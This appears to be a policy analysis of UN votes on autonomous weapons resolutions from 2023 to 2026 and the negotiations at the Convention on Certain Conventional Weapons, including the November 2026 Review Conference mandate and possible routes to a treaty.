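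Most of the NATO members that stopped sponsoring the resolution did not vote against it. In the 2025 plenary, the United States was the only NATO member to vote against it, and Poland and Türkiye were the only ones to abstain. Sponsoring a draft ties a government more closely to the initiative than voting for it does, so the withdrawals may be an early sign of weaker support in Europe that the yes votes do not show.

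### Which states changed their votes

The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions. It voted against the 2025 resolution in the plenary on 1 December 2025, as did Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

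At the same meeting, the United States also voted against a resolution on military AI in general and another on the risks of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the two as pioneering efforts to understand the military consequences of AI. The United States and Israel were the only states to vote against a long-standing text on preventing an arms race in outer space, which 177 states supported. These votes suggest a broader change in how the United States treated UN disarmament resolutions that year.

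Two other states moved from abstention to opposition. North Korea abstained in 2023 and voted against in 2024 and 2025. Israel abstained in 2023 and voted against in the 2025 plenary. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) mentions the 2023 abstentions of Israel and Iran in its headline. Argentina, Nicaragua and Poland abstained in the 2025 plenary, though none of them had opposed or abstained on the first resolution.

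Four states also stopped voting against or abstaining. India and Mali had voted against in 2023, and Syria and the United Arab Emirates had abstained, but the UN's account of the 2025 plenary vote names none of them. It names only states that voted against or abstained, so these four either voted in favour or did not vote. India's change matters most because it has one of the world's largest armed forces, but the account alone does not establish that it now supports the resolution.

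Only Belarus and Russia opposed all three resolutions in the plenary. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained in the 2023 and 2025 plenary votes.

### How to read the totals

The yes vote in committee fell from 161 in 2024 to 156 in 2025, but its share of the states that voted or abstained rose from 91% to 92%. The total number of those states fell from 177 to 169, and abstentions fell from 13 to 8.

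Votes against rose from three to five, so opposition did not weaken. The General Assembly's rules exclude abstentions when calculating a majority, and by that method the yes share fell slightly, from 98% to 97%. Both changes are small, and neither percentage reflects that one of the new opponents was the United States.

Committee and plenary totals differ because they come from separate votes, weeks apart, and some delegations miss one of them. Governments can also change position in between, as Niger did in 2023. The effect can go either way:

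- In 2023 the yes vote fell by 12 between the committee and the plenary, and ten fewer states took part. The plenary vote was on 22 December, just before the holidays, which may explain some of the absences.
- In 2024 it rose by five. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the increase to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, which all recorded yes votes in the plenary.
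- In 2025 it rose by eight, and the number of states taking part also rose by eight.

Vote counts often differ between the committee and the plenary. Reaching Critical Will lists a vote of 174-2-1 in committee and 177-2-1 in the plenary on the 2025 outer space resolution. A 2024 resolution on further measures in outer space received 122 votes in favour in committee and 128 in the plenary, according to the same source. A fair comparison between years therefore uses the same stage each time. Support for the autonomous weapons resolutions declined from 2023 to 2025 in committee, while in the plenary it rose by 14 votes in 2024 and fell by two in 2025.

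### The 2026 vote

The fourth resolution received 163 votes in favour in the First Committee, seven more than in 2025 and one fewer than in 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The UN has 193 members, so at most 30 can have voted against or abstained. It is unclear who tabled the resolution, what it asks for, which states opposed it, and what the result of any plenary vote was.

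Without the other figures, the rise from 156 could reflect new supporters or better attendance. It is also not known whether the United States voted no again.

### What a yes vote commits a state to

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so a yes vote does not oblige a government to stop developing autonomous weapons, limit their use or join a future treaty. These resolutions placed practical obligations mainly on the UN, which produced the required Secretary-General's report and held the required consultations.

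A yes vote does not show that a state wants a treaty. The United States voted in favour twice while remaining one of the main opponents of a binding treaty, which it could do because the resolutions asked for a report and for talks. The campaign may be right that most states want negotiations, but the evidence has to come from what governments say about a treaty, because none of the first three votes was on whether to negotiate one.

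It is not clear whether the 2026 text did so. If it did, it had no immediate effect, since the CCW's conference in November still ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

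## Have the events and resolutions brought a treaty closer?

States have not started to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the CCW's Review Conference gave the Geneva experts two years to work on "an instrument" and left open whether it would be binding. That is a slightly bigger task than the experts had before. The General Assembly resolutions may have contributed to this change, but there is less reason to credit the side events.

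### Evidence that the campaign had influence

The best evidence is the growing number of governments that support the campaign's main demand, a legally binding instrument. In 2021 UNA-UK, a British charity that promotes the UN's work, wrote that New Zealand had joined 66 other countries in calling for one. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 supporting countries by August 2026. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, estimates that only about a dozen states oppose such an instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

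The timing does not fit well with the idea that the side events won governments' support for a treaty. The campaign's last documented panel at the First Committee was in 2019, and about half of the 130 governments declared their support after that, if the two counts used the same criteria. Panels can influence policy slowly, and other organisers kept holding them. But when Stop Killer Robots thanked governments in May 2025 for building momentum, it singled out Austria's April 2024 conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads", rather than a side event.

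Austria is the clearest link between the panels and the diplomacy. It co-organised the 2018 panel, led the first resolution and joined six other states in October 2026 to propose treaty negotiations. Mexico, the campaign's partner in 2017, was one of those six. But both governments already supported a ban by the end of 2018, so their partnership with the campaign is evidence of cooperation more than persuasion. The panels may have helped these allies plan together or find supporters, but it is not known whether they led any government to change its position.

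The events' influence is harder to see among the sceptical governments that attended. France had attended repeatedly. In November 2026 it still resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. The United States sent diplomats in 2013 and 2014 and later moved from supporting the resolutions to opposing them.

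India, by contrast, moved from opposition to support, apparently because the sponsors changed the text. It voted against the 2023 resolution and abstained in 2024, when its Permanent Mission to the UN argued in *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (2024) that the CCW's experts were already dealing with the full range of concerns. The 2025 resolution concentrated on the CCW and asked for less than the campaign wanted. India voted for it in the First Committee, and in its explanation that year the mission thanked the sponsors for their efforts "to accommodate our concerns".

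### The opponents' arguments and the campaign's replies

Several governments object to the General Assembly's involvement more than to discussion of the weapons. In 2023 the United States voted for the resolution but told the First Committee that it did not support a parallel process or anything else that would undermine the central role of the CCW's experts. The United Nations record for 2023 shows that Russia's delegate opposed the draft as a whole and four of its paragraphs individually. A year later Russia opposed ten paragraphs, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) said both resolutions pursued "an unacceptable goal".

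Holding several sets of talks could produce competing rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that some countries worry parallel processes could fragment the debate and make a common approach harder to reach. In June 2026, an Indian representative warned about the growing number of these processes, according to NDTV.

The campaign replies that the CCW has had enough time. Stop Killer Robots (2024) told the convention's parties that "for more than a decade, the CCW has not been able to deliver". The CCW adopted its most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. Splitting the work does harm if the Geneva talks are productive, but this objection is weak when it comes from a government that also blocks those talks.

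Another argument is that existing law is enough. International humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon, so a new treaty might add little. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia take this position, while other states see gaps in accountability.

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), stressed in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that a commander remains accountable for the use of force, and that a machine cannot be. Opponents of a treaty could agree, because this is already the law. The two sides disagree about whether a commander can fulfil that duty with a weapon whose targets are hard to predict. The campaign wants specific limits on such weapons so that commanders do not have to decide this case by case.

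The campaign also objects to treating compliance with existing law as the only issue. In its August 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots warned that this focus could distract from meaningful human control. For example, the campaign wants to prohibit weapons that target people. Existing law allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants, so it does not address the objection that a machine should not select human targets at all.

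India also cites military need. In 2025 its Permanent Mission to the UN described the CCW as the forum for balancing "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". One reply is that any military advantage may not last. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. The ICRC points to a precedent for acting early, the CCW protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread.

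Blinding lasers are an imperfect precedent because they are a narrow type of weapon, whereas many kinds of weapon can have autonomous functions, and some are already in use. But the campaign's proposal would leave some autonomous weapons lawful, so a government could believe in their military benefits and still accept a treaty.

Israel's reasons are less clear. It voted against the resolution in 2026 and had signalled before the November conference that it was reluctant to accept binding rules.

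### The 2026 deadline

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC jointly called for a treaty by 2026. They renewed the appeal in August 2026, when there was almost no time left to conclude a treaty. The campaign's briefing that month asked states only to launch negotiations before the end of the year. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes Guterres's deadline as one for starting negotiations.

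The briefing also asked governments not to let anyone weaken the experts' draft text in Geneva in September. Stop Killer Robots reported that more than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text.

When the experts began their last session, the chair told them to deliver what their mandate required, "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a United Nations transcript. They adopted a report with a set of elements on 4 September. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) says the two countries had weakened it heavily. Løvold's newsletter comes from Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the November outcome, so its account is not neutral.

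Supporters of a treaty could still use the September text as a starting point. In mid-October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW negotiate a protocol based on it. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan for 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year. The proposal did not specify any prohibitions.

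On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, proposed a slower timetable. His draft mandate provided for 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 in 2028.

Six days later the First Committee approved its fourth resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the text called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The first three resolutions had not asked for negotiations to begin, so this was a clear step towards the campaign's position, although the word "instrument" still allowed for a non-binding result.

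Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots told states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or did not specify an outcome. Løvold reports that the campaign called such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

### The Review Conference in November

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the dispute over observers' speaking rights disrupted the opening on 16 November. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* reports that Russia had used the same objection at an earlier annual CCW meeting, which then had to work informally throughout. The 2026 conference also worked informally all week. Tariq Rauf, the former international nuclear official, told Deen that it never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

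Most participants wanted more than they got. Halfway through the week, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal, and about a dozen states preferred the one-year deadline. The United States proposed spending five years discussing non-binding guidelines.

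Løvold traces how the proposed mandate changed as the supporters of a treaty tried to bring Russia and the United States on board:

| Date | Task proposed for the experts |
|---|---|
| Mid-October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft in 2027 (the seven states) |
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 (Schialer) |
| 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
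| 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law and, "where appropriate", develop further rules |
| 21 November, about 02:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 21 November, by 03:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference agreed shortly before 5 a.m. on a final mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Russia reportedly insisted on the last changes, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

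Accounts differ on how much responsibility the United States shares. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text. Bot Mutiny summarises the views of diplomats who accused Russia of filibustering but said the American delegates were seeking consensus. Both accounts can be true, because a delegation can seek consensus and still want a weak text.

Opposition to a binding treaty also went beyond the five states that had voted against the October resolution. Bot Mutiny lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Germany stopped sponsoring the resolutions after 2023, which may have been an early sign of this position. China, by contrast, had abstained in New York but expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to consider one, so neither its votes there nor Germany's were a good indication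 of their positions in Geneva.

The new CCW mandate is a small advance on earlier ones. At the 2021 Review Conference, the parties told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. In 2023 the task became a set of elements of an instrument, and now it is the instrument itself. None of the three mandates required a binding result, and all kept the consensus rule, which remains the main obstacle to a treaty.

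Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favourably. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, said that states now had to work out which weapons to ban and which to regulate, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate" that did not genuinely prepare the way for a binding instrument. By the test the campaign had set in October, states should have rejected the mandate. Negotiators told NPR that it was better than nothing.

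### Other routes to a treaty

Article 8 of the CCW lets 65 parties bring about a negotiating conference, which offers a way around the consensus rule without leaving the convention. In its August briefing, the campaign recommended this route if the November conference failed to agree a mandate for negotiations. The 66 parties that had endorsed the experts' draft as a basis for negotiations would be just enough, although overriding Russia and the United States would be harder for them than endorsing a text in principle. Some may also prefer to wait for the results of the talks in 2027 and 2028.

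The General Assembly could instead open negotiations. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes the Assembly as more flexible than the CCW and as a place to apply moral and political pressure. Negotiations there would also include the countries outside the CCW. Their exclusion from negotiations in Geneva caused a protest on the last day of the Review Conference, when Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair.

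But the 163 votes in October were for negotiations within the CCW, and the states that cast them might not support a rival process. India supported the 2025 resolution while insisting that the CCW was the right forum. In 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots, opponents prevented the Assembly from mandating negotiations.

A group of willing governments could also negotiate outside the UN, as states did for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Diplomats call this an "Oslo Process", after the talks that produced the cluster munitions treaty. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that treaty, said that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Rauf told Deen that the choice would depend on the results of the next two years in Geneva and on whether supporters had the political will to move.

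Governments have so far not moved the talks out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The campaign began calling for another route in 2019 and repeated the call at the CCW that November, in a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2019). Seven years later it was still asking the CCW for a mandate. Each failed conference strengthens the argument for leaving the CCW, but the campaign's repeated warnings lose force if no government acts on them.

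The main objection to both a General Assembly treaty and an Oslo Process is that Russia, the United States and Israel could stay out, so the treaty would not bind some of the countries with the most advanced military technology. States that join may also leave later. Burkhalter (2026) notes that several countries have withdrawn from the landmine convention. The campaign responded in its August briefing that states "that still value international law" must go ahead without the others. Such a treaty could limit what its members do and put pressure on outsiders, but it would restrain the military powers more slowly and with less certainty.

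Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol in November, according to Bot Mutiny. The CCW works by consensus, so it could adopt that protocol only if Russia did not object. Ukraine may not accept a treaty that would limit its own weapons while Russia stayed outside.
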